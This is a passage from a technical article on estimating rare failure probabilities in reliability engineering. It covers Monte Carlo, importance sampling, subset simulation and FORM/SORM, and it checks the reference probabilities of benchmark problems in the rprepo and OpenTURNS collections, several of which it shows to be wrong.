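# Benchmark problems with known failure probabilities in reliability engineering and rare-event simulation

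## Rare-event probabilities and the methods that estimate them

Reliability engineering studies how likely a structure, a machine or a network is to fail. For a well-designed system, this probability is very small. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) gives a range of roughly 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ in the reliability literature. Engineers mostly compute such probabilities because observing enough failures would take too long. They describe uncertain loads and material strengths with probability distributions, run a computer model of the system on random inputs, and count how often the modeled system fails. Probabilists who work on queues, insurance losses or communication networks use a similar approach, which they call rare-event simulation. Both fields test their methods by comparing estimates with a reference probability, which is already known from a formula, a numerical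 solution or a very long simulation.

Engineers need benchmark problems with known failure probabilities because experience almost never reveals an error in the estimate of a tiny probability. Suppose an analysis puts a bridge's chance of collapse at one in a million per year, but the true figure is one in a hundred thousand. The bridge will almost certainly stand for decades in either case. The calculation may not reveal the error either. A method that overlooks half of the ways a system can fail still gives a plausible estimate, often with a narrow error bar, and the mistake shows only when someone compares the estimate with the correct value.

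### Failure as a region of the input space

Take a system with d random inputs, written together as X, with joint density f. A limit-state function g (many papers say performance function) turns one set of inputs into a number that is zero or negative exactly when the system fails. The failure probability is then

p = P(g(X) ≤ 0) = ∫ f(x) dx, over all x with g(x) ≤ 0.

*Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) uses this convention. Zuev instead counts a failure when a response, such as a roof's displacement, exceeds a critical value. The two conventions agree if g is defined as the critical value minus the response.

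The integral is hard to compute because the failure region is not known explicitly. To find out whether a single x belongs to it, an engineer has to run the model, often a slow finite element calculation. Each run counts as one function evaluation, the usual unit of computational effort in engineering comparisons. A regular grid is infeasible because n points along each of d inputs require nᵈ evaluations, and Zuev notes that a thousand inputs is not unusual, for instance when the load on a building is a random history cut into many time steps.

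Most methods first transform the inputs into independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. If an input is already normal and independent of the rest, this means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The more general Rosenblatt and Nataf transformations handle other cases. The result is standard normal space, whose points are usually written u. This space is useful because of its symmetry. The density at a point depends only on the distance from the origin, and it falls very fast as that distance grows.

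Engineers also express p on a more convenient scale using the reliability index β, defined by p = Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Reliability index β | Failure probability p | About one failure in | Crude Monte Carlo samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28 × 10⁻² | 44 | 4,300 |
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 740 | 74,000 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,000 | 3.2 million |
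| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 million | 350 million |

In the simplest test problem, the system fails when u lies beyond a flat boundary at distance β from the origin. The failure region is a half-space with probability exactly Φ(−β) in any number of dimensions, so a tester can choose the failure probability first and then set β to match. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) remark in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the half-space appears in virtually every applied paper that proposes a new importance sampling scheme. They also call it a favourable case, so success on it is weak evidence for a new scheme.

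### What crude Monte Carlo costs

Crude Monte Carlo draws N inputs from their true distribution and takes the fraction that fail. Write I for the outcome of one draw, 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p. Since I² = I, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent draws leaves the mean alone and divides the variance by N. The relative error, meaning the standard deviation of the estimator divided by the true probability, is therefore

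√(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)).

Estimating a failure probability p by crude Monte Carlo with a coefficient of variation of 0.1 requires N = 100(1 − p)/p samples. For p = 10⁻⁶ that is about 10⁸ samples, or a little over three years of computing at one second per model run. When p is small, this level of accuracy requires about 100 observed failures on average, whatever the value of p.

The formula includes neither the dimension d nor the shape of the failure region. Crude Monte Carlo is slow but very robust, so engineers often use it to check other methods. It can mislead, however, when the sample is small. With 100,000 draws and p = 10⁻⁶, there is a 90% chance that no draw fails, in which case the estimate and the variance computed from the sample are both zero.

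### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can reduce the computation needed by drawing inputs from a different density h under which failure is more common. Each draw is weighted by the likelihood ratio w(x) = f(x)/h(x), which corrects for sampling from h instead of f. The estimate is the average over N draws from h, counting each draw's weight if the system fails and zero if it does not. Its expected value is p as long as h is positive at every failure point where f is positive. The main difficulty is choosing an h that keeps the variance low.

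The ideal h is the input distribution restricted to the failure region, which equals f(x)/p on failures and zero elsewhere. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this zero-variance distribution directly, because writing it down requires the unknown p. It serves instead as a target for sampling densities, which should resemble the distribution of the inputs given that the system has failed.

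Exponential tilting is the classical way to move towards that target. For one random variable with density f, it multiplies the density by exp(θx) and renormalises:

h(x) = exp(θx − μ(θ)) f(x), where μ(θ) = log E[exp(θX)].

The likelihood ratio is then exp(μ(θ) − θx). For a standard normal variable, μ(θ) = θ²/2, and tilting moves the mean from 0 to θ. In older papers, tilted distributions are called "twisted". One such paper, *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities* (Sadowsky, 1996), unifies earlier special-case proofs that these distributions are asymptotically the best choice.

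If failure means that a standard normal variable exceeds 5, then p = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, and tilting with θ = 5 makes about half of the draws fail. The variance of the weighted draws implies a 10% relative error after roughly 570 samples, compared with 350 million for crude Monte Carlo. But tilting requires E[exp(θX)] to be finite, which rules out heavy-tailed variables, and it can perform very badly when the event can happen in more than one way.

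### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in 2001. Probabilists know the wider family to which it belongs as splitting. The method keeps the original input distribution and replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. Twenty heads in a row is rare, but each further head, given the ones before, has probability one half. In the same way, if the failure region F sits inside a series of nested larger sets F₁ ⊃ F₂ ⊃ … ⊃ F_L, then

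P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given F_L).

A coin-tosser knows the intermediate events in advance. For a bridge model they have to come out of the computation, which proceeds as follows.

1. Draw n points from the standard normal distribution and evaluate g at each. Usually none of them fails.
2. Sort the points by g and set a threshold so that a fixed fraction p₀ of them, typically 0.1, lies below it. The set F₁ consists of all inputs with g below this threshold, and the estimate of P(F₁) is p₀ by construction.
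3. Keep the np₀ points in F₁ as seeds. From each seed run a Markov chain, a sequence in which every point is a random modification of the previous one, until F₁ holds n points again.
4. Sort these new points, set a lower threshold, and repeat. Stop when at least np₀ of the current points are genuine failures.
5. If this takes L thresholds and the last level contains n_F failures, the estimate is p₀ multiplied by itself L times, times n_F/n.

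Step 3 needs a Markov chain that samples the normal distribution restricted to F₁. This is usually done with the Modified Metropolis algorithm, which proposes a nearby value for each coordinate separately and accepts it with probability min(1, φ(new)/φ(old)), where φ is the standard normal density. A coordinate whose proposal is rejected keeps its old value. The algorithm then evaluates g at the assembled candidate. If the candidate lies in F₁, the chain moves there; otherwise it repeats the old point. The points of a chain are therefore correlated, and n of them carry less information than n independent draws. Very small steps increase the correlation because successive points barely differ, and very large steps increase it because most candidates are rejected.

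The choice of p₀ is also a compromise, since a smaller value means fewer levels but more samples in each. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives the customary range as 0.1 to 0.3.

Zuev applies the method to a half-plane with a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰. With n = 1,000 and p₀ = 0.1, the run went through nine intermediate levels, used 9,100 function evaluations and returned 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. This estimate is 58% too high, but crude Monte Carlo with the same number of evaluations would almost certainly return zero. The result comes from a single run on the easiest geometry. The thresholds lead towards failure only if low values of g lie on the way there, and some test functions do not meet this condition.

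### The design point, FORM and SORM

The oldest methods in the field use no random sampling. They look for the design point, which is the failure point nearest the origin in standard normal space. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) explains that this is also the most likely failure point, because the density depends only on distance from the origin. The methods find it by minimising that distance subject to g(u) ≤ 0.

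The first-order reliability method (FORM) then replaces the boundary of the failure region, g(u) = 0, with its tangent plane at the design point. This approximates the failure region as a half-space, which has probability Φ(−β₀), where β₀ is the distance from the origin to the design point. β₀ equals the reliability index β if the failure region is actually a half-space and otherwise approximates it, though many papers use the same letter for both.

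The second-order method, SORM, fits a parabolic surface instead, so that the curvature of the boundary counts. Its best-known formula comes from Karl Breitung in 1984. In FFPACK's *Second order reliability method*, a page of software documentation, it reads

p ≈ Φ(−β₀) × ∏ (1 + kᵢβ₀)^(−1/2),

where the product runs over the d − 1 principal curvatures kᵢ of the boundary at the design point. A curvature is positive where the boundary bends away from the origin, which makes the failure region smaller than the half-space. The formula is meant for large β₀.

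The difference is visible in an example from *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017), where g(u) = β₀²/2 − u₁u₂ and failure occurs when the product of the two inputs exceeds β₀²/2. There are two design points, one where both inputs are positive and one where both are negative. The failure boundary has a curvature of 1/β₀ at each point, so each contributes Φ(−β₀)/√2, and SORM gives √2 Φ(−β₀) in total. Breitung shows that the exact probability approaches the same expression as β₀ grows. At β₀ = √12, about 3.46, numerical integration gives 3.70 × 10⁻⁴ and SORM gives 3.76 × 10⁻⁴, which is under 2% too high. FORM applied to one design point gives 2.66 × 10⁻⁴, which is 28% too low, and an analyst who stopped searching after finding that point would have no reason to suspect the error.

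FORM's error can grow much larger with more inputs. Der Kiureghian (2024), in *Time-Variant Reliability Analysis by FORM and SORM*, says the error depends on the nonlinearity of the boundary and the number of dimensions, and Breitung's formula shows how the two combine. With 100 inputs and kᵢβ₀ = 0.1 in every direction, the correction factor is about 0.009, so FORM would overstate the failure probability more than a hundredfold even though the boundary curves only slightly in each direction.

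According to *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023), the search for the design point also relies on g decreasing towards the most central failure point. Otherwise, it may converge to a different point. Neither FORM nor SORM provides an error bar. The design point is still useful to sampling methods, since it is the natural place to centre an importance sampling density.

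### When a method counts as efficient

A method that performs well at one value of p may not perform well at a smaller one. Probabilists therefore study families of problems in which the event becomes increasingly rare, and ask how fast the required sample size grows. They usually measure accuracy by the relative variance, which is the square of the relative error. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) calls it the most common measure of accuracy for importance sampling. Let Z be the contribution of a single weighted draw, with mean p. Two criteria are common in the literature.

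- **Bounded relative error:** Var(Z)/p² stays below a fixed bound as p goes to zero. A fixed number of samples then achieves the same relative accuracy however rare the event is.
- **Logarithmic efficiency**, also called asymptotic efficiency: log E[Z²] / log p tends to 2. No unbiased estimator can do better than 2, because E[Z²] is never less than p². Crude Monte Carlo has E[Z²] = p and scores 1. The criterion lets E[Z²]/p² grow, but more slowly than any power of 1/p.

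Bounded relative error is a stronger property than logarithmic efficiency, but it is often hard to achieve. *Efficient Estimation in the Tails of Gaussian Copulas* (2016) attributes the popularity of logarithmic efficiency to this difficulty. The tilted estimator for the probability p that a normal variable exceeds b is logarithmically efficient, but its relative error is unbounded because E[Z²]/p² grows roughly like 1.25b. This growth is slow enough that about 1,200 samples still give 10% accuracy at b = 10, where p is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

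Both criteria judge an estimator by its variance, which can make it look better or worse than it is. Beh and colleagues study the half-space, sampling from the normal density that best matches the distribution of failures. As the event becomes rarer, the ratio of the estimate to the true probability converges to 1, provided the sample size grows without limit, however slowly. Yet the estimator fails both criteria because its variance is infinite. The sampling density is so narrow that very distant failure points, which rarely appear in the sample, carry enormous weights.

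### Why a small standard error proves little

In a real problem, the analyst does not know the variance of the failure probability estimate and has to estimate it from the same draws used to estimate the probability. If those draws miss part of the failure region, both estimates omit that part's contribution.

Suppose a system fails when a standard normal variable is above 4 or below −4. The failure probability is 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst who knows only of the upper region uses importance sampling with 10,000 draws from a normal distribution shifted to centre on 4. The chance that any of them lands below −4 is less than one in a hundred billion. The estimate comes out near 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value, with a reported relative error of about 2%. Repeat runs will give similar results, so they won't reveal the mistake.

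How much a missed failure region matters depends on which region it is. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that the standard advice to aim at every region that could contribute is often overcautious. In one of their examples, a ten-step random walk can cross a level at any step, which gives ten separate points to tilt towards. With 10,000 samples in the rarest setting, tilting towards the most likely point alone gave 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, while a mixture over all ten gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ with a confidence interval twice as wide. They prove that a single tilt suffices at moderate sample sizes when one point is strictly the most likely and the event is rare enough. In the example with ±4 the two points tie, and the theorem then requires tilting towards both. Bai and colleagues warn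 of underestimation and recommend the older criteria wherever an analyst can find all the regions. Their argument is persuasive for problems whose geometry is understood, but it is less helpful when the analyst does not know whether a second region exists.

Missing draws can cause the same problem within a single region. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) use draws of 100 fair-coin tosses to estimate the total probability of all outcomes of 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, which is 1. Nearly all of that probability comes from outcomes near 70 heads, but a fair coin produces 70 or more only about four times in 100,000. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small in runs of up to a million draws, but the exact value, which can be computed here, is about 1.7 at a million draws, larger than the quantity being estimated.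 Chatterjee and Diaconis conclude that a small estimated variance is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. They also prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will very probably have passed the test for convergence. Their bound on that sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem matters in principle but has no direct practical use.

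The shape of the distribution of estimates can also cause problems in subset simulation. Breitung repeated the method 500 times on the product function above and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, while their logarithms were close to normal. An interval of two standard deviations on either side of the estimate does not fit such a distribution, even if the standard deviation is correct.

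Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different check. They trust the result only if the largest weight's expected share of the sum of all weights is small. This check correctly flags small samples as inadequate in the coin example, but they also give an example where it fails. The target distribution puts slightly more than half of its probability on one of N values, and the sampling distribution picks all N values with equal probability. Until a draw hits that one value, every weight is exactly one half, so the largest has a negligible share of the sum, and the estimate of a total that should be 1 stays at 0.5.

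## How a reference probability is computed and checked

Fekhari, Baudin and colleagues (2021) present *otbenchmark*, a software package of 26 reliability problems whose reference probabilities come from formulas, numerical solutions and very long simulations. They call a benchmark without an accurate reference "worthless".

Most of those problems come from rprepo's *Reliability problems*, the public repository of a 2019 black-box competition. The organisers announced in rprepo's *Results* that they had released every function and reference answer, so anyone can recompute the answers. Labels such as RP107 are the repository's problem numbers.

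### Formulas and numerical solutions

RP107 fails when the sum of ten independent standard normal variables exceeds 5√10. The sum is itself normal, with standard deviation √10, so the failure region is a half-space at distance 5 and p = Φ(−5) = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. RP54 fails when the sum of 20 independent exponential variables with mean 1 is at most c = 8.951. Such a sum has a gamma distribution, which gives

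p = e^(−c) × Σ c^k/k!, over all k from 20 upwards.

About a dozen terms are enough to get 9.906 × 10⁻⁴.

A probability computed from a formula has no sampling error, but it can still have rounding error. Fekhari and colleagues note that an ordinary Python floating-point number carries 15 to 17 decimal digits. A program that computes Φ(−9) as 1 − Φ(9) therefore returns zero, because Φ(9) rounds to 1. The correct value is 1.13 × 10⁻¹⁹, which a program can obtain by computing the tail probability directly.

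Where no formula exists, numerical integration (quadrature) often does nearly as well, provided that the problem has few variables or reduces to few. RP22 has the limit-state function

g = 2.5 − (X₁ + X₂)/√2 + 0.1(X₁ − X₂)²

with two standard normal inputs. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns it into g = 2.5 − U + 0.2V², where U and V are again independent standard normals. For a fixed V the failure probability is Φ(−2.5 − 0.2V²), so only the average over V remains. Adding up the integrand at 13 points from −3 to 3, spaced 0.5 apart, and multiplying by the spacing gives 4.2073 × 10⁻³. With a spacing of 1 the result changes by only two parts in 100,000. Comparing two spacings in this way is the usual check on quadrature error. The repository lists 4.16 × 10⁻³, about 1% too low.

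For a system that moves between discrete states, such as a queue or a machine with spare parts, the numerical solution is a set of linear equations. Let h(x) be the probability that a system now in state x fails before it reaches its safe state. Then h is 1 in every failed state and 0 in the safe state, and everywhere else

h(x) = Σ P(x, y) h(y), over all states y,

where P(x, y) is the probability of moving from x to y in one step. Take a queue in which the next event is an arrival with probability 1/3 and a departure with probability 2/3, and let failure mean that it grows from one customer to 20 before it empties. This gives 19 equations, whose solution is h(1) = 1/(2²⁰ − 1), or about 9.54 × 10⁻⁷. Larger models rarely have such a neat answer, but the equations remain solvable to many digits as long as the computer can hold all the states. If the chain has infinitely many states, the analyst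 has to cut it off somewhere, then move the cut-off to see whether the answer changes.

### Very long simulations

With crude Monte Carlo, a reference accurate to 1% takes about 10,000 observed failures. *Check reliability problems reference probabilities*, from the documentation of OpenTURNS, the open-source software on which otbenchmark runs, gave each of the 26 problems five minutes of crude Monte Carlo. This allowed between 54 million and 1.84 billion function evaluations per problem. The relative error was 0.002% for RP55, which has a failure probability of 0.56, and 6% for RP28, which has a failure probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. OpenTURNS's *Compute reference probabilities with Monte-Carlo* reports no significant digits for the RP28 estimate.

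Eight of the 26 stored references fell outside the 95% interval from this simulation, where chance alone would produce one or two. Rounding accounts for some of them. For example, RP53's reference of 3.13 × 10⁻² lies just below an interval that starts at 3.131 × 10⁻². Rounding does not explain RP60, whose reference of 4.56 × 10⁻² is more than 60 standard errors above the simulated 4.48 × 10⁻². According to the documentation, all the suspicious references are close to the simulated values in absolute terms, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, since any two small probabilities are close in absolute terms.

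Moustapha and colleagues ran crude Monte Carlo until its relative error fell to 1%. For their four rarest problems, they switched to subset simulation with very large samples, which takes much less computing. However, subset simulation is also one of the methods they compare, so if it tends to miss part of a failure region, the reference probability can have the same error as the estimate being checked.

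### What an inexact reference does to a comparison

A comparison cannot resolve differences in bias smaller than the error in the reference probability. If a method's estimates average 2% above the true probability and the reference is also 2% too high, the method appears unbiased. Repeating the method a thousand times does not help, because repetition averages out the noise in the estimates but does not reduce the error in the reference.

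For RP107, OpenTURNS's *Benchmark the reliability solvers on the problems* uses the repository's value of 2.92 × 10⁻⁷ as the reference. FORM returned 2.867 × 10⁻⁷, which is exactly right because the boundary is a plane. Importance sampling centred on the design point returned 2.929 × 10⁻⁷, which is 2.2% too high. Measured against the stored reference, though, FORM has an error of 1.8% and importance sampling one of 0.3%, so the less accurate result appears more accurate.

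Errors of this size become much smaller if a study scores the reliability index β instead of p. A small relative change in p produces a relative change in β that is smaller by a factor of roughly β². At β = 4.8, a 5% error in the reference probability becomes an error of about 0.2% in β. Moustapha and colleagues score β, so small reference errors should have little effect on their rankings. However, scoring β also makes the methods' own errors look smaller. When they rank methods by computational effort, they accept an error of up to 5% in β, which at β = 5 allows any probability estimate between 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁶.

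### The product of two normal variables

Two of the repository's problems concern the product Z = X₁X₂ of independent standard normal variables. RP75 fails when Z is at least 3, and RP111 when |Z| is at least 12.5. Both failure probabilities can be derived exactly in a few lines.

Given X₁ = x, the product is normal with standard deviation |x|. Averaging its density over x gives

f(z) = (1/π) ∫ (1/x) exp(−x²/2 − z²/(2x²)) dx, for x from 0 to ∞.

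Now substitute x = √|z| × e^(s/2). The exponent becomes −|z| cosh s, and dx/x becomes ds/2. Since cosh is symmetric, the integral over all s is twice the integral over positive s, so

f(z) = (1/π) ∫ exp(−|z| cosh s) ds = K₀(|z|)/π, for s from 0 to ∞,

where K₀ is a standard function, the modified Bessel function of the second kind of order 0. The probability of exceeding a level c is the area under this density beyond c:

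P(Z > c) = (1/π) ∫ K₀(z) dz, for z from c to ∞,

which equals (1/π) ∫ exp(−c cosh s)/cosh s ds, for s from 0 to ∞.

The last form is easy to compute by hand. For c = 3, summing the integrand at s = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, with half weight on the first value, gives P(Z > 3) = 9.819 × 10⁻³. OpenTURNS's *RP75 analysis and 2D graphics* lists 0.00981929872154689. For RP111, the same calculation with c = 12.5 and a spacing of 0.25, doubled to include negative products, gives 8.035 × 10⁻⁷.

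Breitung's preprint uses the same product function, but its equation 5 is wrong and can't serve as an exact reference. It gives the failure probability as K₀(β₀²/2)/π, which is the density at the threshold, not the area beyond it. At a threshold of 3 this comes to 1.106 × 10⁻², about 13% too high, and at 12.5 it is still nearly 4% too high. The next equation, an approximation to K₀ for large arguments, lacks a factor of 2 under the square root. His limiting result, √2 Φ(−β₀), is still correct, because the ratio of the density to the tail area approaches 1 as the threshold grows.

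### Recomputing the repository's answers

| Problem | rprepo | Moustapha and colleagues | OpenTURNS, 95% interval | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP54, sum of 20 exponentials | 9.98 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.79 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.88 to 9.97 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.91 × 10⁻⁴ |
| RP75, product at least 3 | 1.07 × 10⁻² | 9.80 × 10⁻³ | 9.81 to 9.82 × 10⁻³ | 9.82 × 10⁻³ |
| RP107, plane at distance 5 | 2.92 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.85 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.30 to 3.20 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ |
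| RP111, absolute product at least 12.5 | 7.65 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.83 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.41 to 8.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.04 × 10⁻⁷ |

According to a note in the repository, most of its probabilities come from numerical methods that converge to the exact solution, and because those methods stop at some point, users may find a small difference in the second decimal of the number in scientific notation. RP54 and RP107 barely fit that description, with differences of 0.07 and 0.05. The probabilities for RP75 and RP111 are 9% too high and about 5% too low, and these errors are too large for the note to explain. The tolerance is also uneven in relative terms, since one unit in the second decimal is 1% of 1.00 but only 0.1% of 9.99.

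The simulated intervals reveal the errors in RP54 and RP75 but not those in RP107 and RP111. For RP111, the interval contains all three candidate values. Separating 7.65 from 8.04 by three standard errors would take about 5 billion draws, roughly three times as many as OpenTURNS used. For RP107, it would take about 90 billion. The formulas determine the correct value for both problems with almost no computation.

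Three other problems have much larger errors. The repository gives 7.52 × 10⁻³ for RP14 and 6.14 × 10⁻⁶ for RP25, where OpenTURNS now has 7.73 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.15 × 10⁻⁵. For RP31, which fails when 2 − X₂ + (4X₁)⁴ ≤ 0, the repository gives 1.80 × 10⁻⁴, but averaging Φ(−2 − 256X₁⁴) over X₁ gives 3.23 × 10⁻³, eighteen times as much. Fekhari and colleagues copied all three repository values into their table of references, although their results contradicted them. On RP14 all five of their methods returned between 7.0 and 9.0 × 10⁻⁴, so a reader who trusted the reference would conclude that every method was off by a factor of about ten. OpenTURNS has since corrected these three values and the one for RP75, but its list of "exact" probabilities still has the repository's figures for RP54, RP107 and RP111.

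Some mistakes are visible without solving anything. The repository computes β from p, so the two columns ought to agree:

- RP202, a finite element model with 225 inputs, has p = 6.03 × 10⁻⁵ beside β = 3.43. That probability corresponds to β of about 3.84, while β = 3.43 corresponds to 3.02 × 10⁻⁴, five times as large. No formula can decide between them, so someone has to run the model.
- RP75 has β = 2.33, which matches the exact probability. The listed 1.07 × 10⁻² would give 2.30.
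- RP55 has p = 0.36 beside β = −0.15. A negative β means that failure is more likely than not, and −0.15 corresponds to 0.56. The function depends only on the difference between two uniform variables, and direct calculation confirms 0.560.
- RP38 has p = 8.10 × 10⁻³ beside β = 2.48, where 2.40 would be right. Here the probability is the sound figure, within about 0.5% of the simulated value.

RP38's formula also contains an error. X₂³ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving the formula without X₃, one of the seven inputs. With average inputs, the response is then about 22 against a failure threshold of 155,900, so the system practically never fails. Putting X₃³ in the denominator instead raises the response to about a third of the threshold, which is compatible with a failure probability near 1%. Someone who programs the formula as written could mistake this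 error for a bug in their estimator.

### Checks for a curator

A few routine checks would have caught most of these errors. Such checks take little effort compared with the effort wasted on a comparison that uses wrong reference probabilities.

1. Recompute β from p for every entry. This flags RP202, RP75, RP55 and RP38, but it misses RP14, whose two figures roughly agree and are both wrong.
2. Look for a formula or a reduction to one dimension before starting a simulation. A sum of normals, a sum of exponentials, or a function that becomes simple once one input is fixed will often give more digits than a billion draws.
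3. Obtain the answer by two routes that share no code, and program at least one of them from the written definition. This tests the formula, the distribution parameters and the failure convention along with the number.
4. For quadrature or linear equations, refine the grid or move the cut-off until the digits that matter stop changing. Compute small tails directly, never as 1 minus something close to 1.
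5. For simulation, work out in advance how many failures it takes to detect the smallest error of interest. Publish the interval with the estimate, and do not use the method under test to produce the reference if any alternative exists.
6. Store the value with more digits than a comparison will need, together with the method that produced it. OpenTURNS asks for a constant wherever possible, and for a unit test when the program computes the answer from adjustable settings. Such a test guards against accidental changes, though it will protect a wrong constant just as faithfully.
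7. When a reference changes, give the collection a new version number and rescore the earlier results.

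## Standard test functions in structural reliability

Most standard test problems in structural reliability are small, typically with two inputs and a one-line limit-state function, so they are easy to program, plot and check. Each has one main difficulty, such as a bend in the failure boundary or a second failure region, which makes it easier to tell why a method went wrong.

| Problem | Inputs | Limit-state function g | Failure probability |
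|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | d standard normal | β − (u₁ + … + u_d)/√d | Φ(−β) |
| RP22 | 2 standard normal | 2.5 − (X₁ + X₂)/√2 + 0.1(X₁ − X₂)² | 4.21 × 10⁻³ |
| RP24 | 2 normal, mean 10, standard deviation 3 | 2.5 − 0.2357(X₁ − X₂) + 0.00463(X₁ + X₂ − 20)⁴ | 2.86 × 10⁻³ |
| RP31 | 2 standard normal | 2 − X₂ + (4X₁)⁴ | 3.23 × 10⁻³ |
| RP8 | 6 lognormal | X₁ + 2X₂ + 2X₃ + X₄ − 5X₅ − 5X₆ | 7.90 × 10⁻⁴ |
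| Parabola | 2 standard normal | 5 − u₂ − 0.5(u₁ − 0.1)² | 3.01 × 10⁻³ |
| RP33 | 3 standard normal | min(3√3 − X₁ − X₂ − X₃, 3 − X₃) | 2.57 × 10⁻³ |
| RP89 | 2 standard normal | min(8 − X₁² − X₂, 6 − X₁/5 − X₂) | 5.43 × 10⁻³ |
| RP57 | 2 standard normal | min(max(3 − X₁² + X₂³, 2 − X₁ − 8X₂), (X₁ + 3)² + (X₂ + 3)² − 4) | 2.84 × 10⁻² |
| RP63 | 100 standard normal | 0.1(X₂² + … + X₁₀₀²) − X₁ − 4.5 | 3.79 × 10⁻⁴ |
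| RP201 | 21 standard normal | finite element model | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ |
| RP213 | 13 standard normal | finite element model | 2.84 × 10⁻⁴ |

The numbered problems are in rprepo's catalogue. Results below without a cited source are from single runs by OpenTURNS. Its importance sampling takes 10,000 draws from a normal density centred on the FORM design point, and its subset simulation uses 10,000 points per level.

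### Flat and curved boundaries

The plane isolates the effect of dimension. *Reliability analysis examples* (2018), a set of six benchmark problems from the Engineering Risk Analysis Group at the Technical University of Munich, gives it in the form shown in the table. Dividing the sum by √d keeps the boundary at distance β from the origin for any d. If a method gets worse when a tester raises the number of inputs from 2 to 1,000, that increase is the only possible cause.

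RP22 has a curved limit state, so the FORM estimate, Φ(−2.5) = 6.21 × 10⁻³, is 48% too high. The curvature at the design point is 0.4, so SORM multiplies the FORM estimate by (1 + 0.4 × 2.5)^(−1/2), or about 0.71, which brings it within 5% of the exact value.

RP24 looks similar, but SORM fails on it as well. In rotated standard normal coordinates, its limit-state function is 2.5 − U + 1.5V⁴. The fourth-power term has zero curvature at the design point, so SORM gives the same estimate as FORM, 6.21 × 10⁻³, which is more than twice the true value. RP31 is a more extreme case. Its failure region is only half a unit wide at X₂ = 3, and both methods overstate the failure probability sevenfold. Importance sampling around the design point removes most of the error because the samples show where the boundary actually lies. On RP24, with a target relative error of 10%, it gave an estimate of 2.84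 × 10⁻³ after 725 function evaluations, while crude Monte Carlo needed 33,204.

### Inputs that are not normal

RP8, listed in rprepo as a six-dimensional hyperplane, has a flat failure boundary in its original variables. The boundary is curved in standard normal space because the inputs are lognormal. FORM underestimates the failure probability by 16%, while SORM's estimate is within 1%.

The shape of the input distributions also strongly affects the failure probability in this problem. The limit-state function has a mean of 270 and a standard deviation of 74.4. If all six inputs were normal with the same means and standard deviations, the reliability index would be 270/74.4 = 3.63 and the failure probability would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, less than a fifth of the actual value.

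FORM and SORM are much less accurate for RP54, the sum of 20 exponential variables. FORM overstates the failure probability by a factor of 56 and SORM by a factor of 3.6, because the failure boundary curves in many directions at once.

### Several failure regions and systems of components

The parabola, also from the Munich set, has two design points. They lie on either side of the axis at distances of 2.91 and 3.09, which differ because of the small shift of 0.1 in the formula. An optimiser can therefore find the nearest failure point and still miss about a third of the failure probability. FORM at the nearer point gives 1.83 × 10⁻³, which is 39% too low. Adding the half-space at the other point raises the estimate to 2.82 × 10⁻³.

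A sphere is the limiting case, with failure in every direction. The Munich version has two inputs and fails outside a circle of radius 5.26, so its failure probability is exp(−5.26²/2), or 9.8 × 10⁻⁷. Every point on the circle is a design point, and FORM at any one of them would underestimate the failure probability by a factor of nearly 14. An adjustable exponent changes g on both sides of the circle without moving the circle. If a method's estimates change with the exponent, it must use the values of g and not only whether the system fails.

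Engineers often build a system's limit-state function, g, from those of its components. A series system, like a chain, fails when any component fails, so its g is the minimum of the components' functions. A parallel system fails only when all its components fail, so its g is the maximum.

RP33 is a series system of two planes, each at distance 3 from the origin. FORM and SORM account for only one plane and give Φ(−3) = 1.35 × 10⁻³, about half the true failure probability. Importance sampling from one design point gives 2.58 × 10⁻³, correct to within sampling error. The directions to the two planes are only 55 degrees apart, so about a tenth of the draws centered on one plane's design point also land beyond the other plane.

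The most striking error in the OpenTURNS results is on RP89, which has two components. One is a plane 5.88 from the origin, with a negligible failure probability. The other is a parabola with two design points at distance 2.78, which accounts for practically all failures. At the origin, the plane's function equals 6 and the parabola's equals 8, so a search that follows the smaller value moves toward the plane. FORM returned a failure probability of 2.0 × 10⁻⁹, too low by a factor of 2.7 million, and the estimate from importance sampling at the same point was still 77 times too low. A component's function value is a poor guide to how close the component is to failing unless all components use the same scale.

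RP57's limit-state function combines a minimum and a maximum. The system fails if two components fail together, or if the inputs fall inside a disc of radius 2 centred on (−3, −3). The disc is surrounded by safe points and holds a little over a quarter of the failure probability. FORM, SORM and importance sampling all returned a failure probability of zero. Subset simulation gave 2.68 × 10⁻², about 6% too low.

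### The four-branch series system

The best-known system problem has two independent standard normal inputs and four components:

g = min of
- 3 + 0.1(x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ + x₂)/√2
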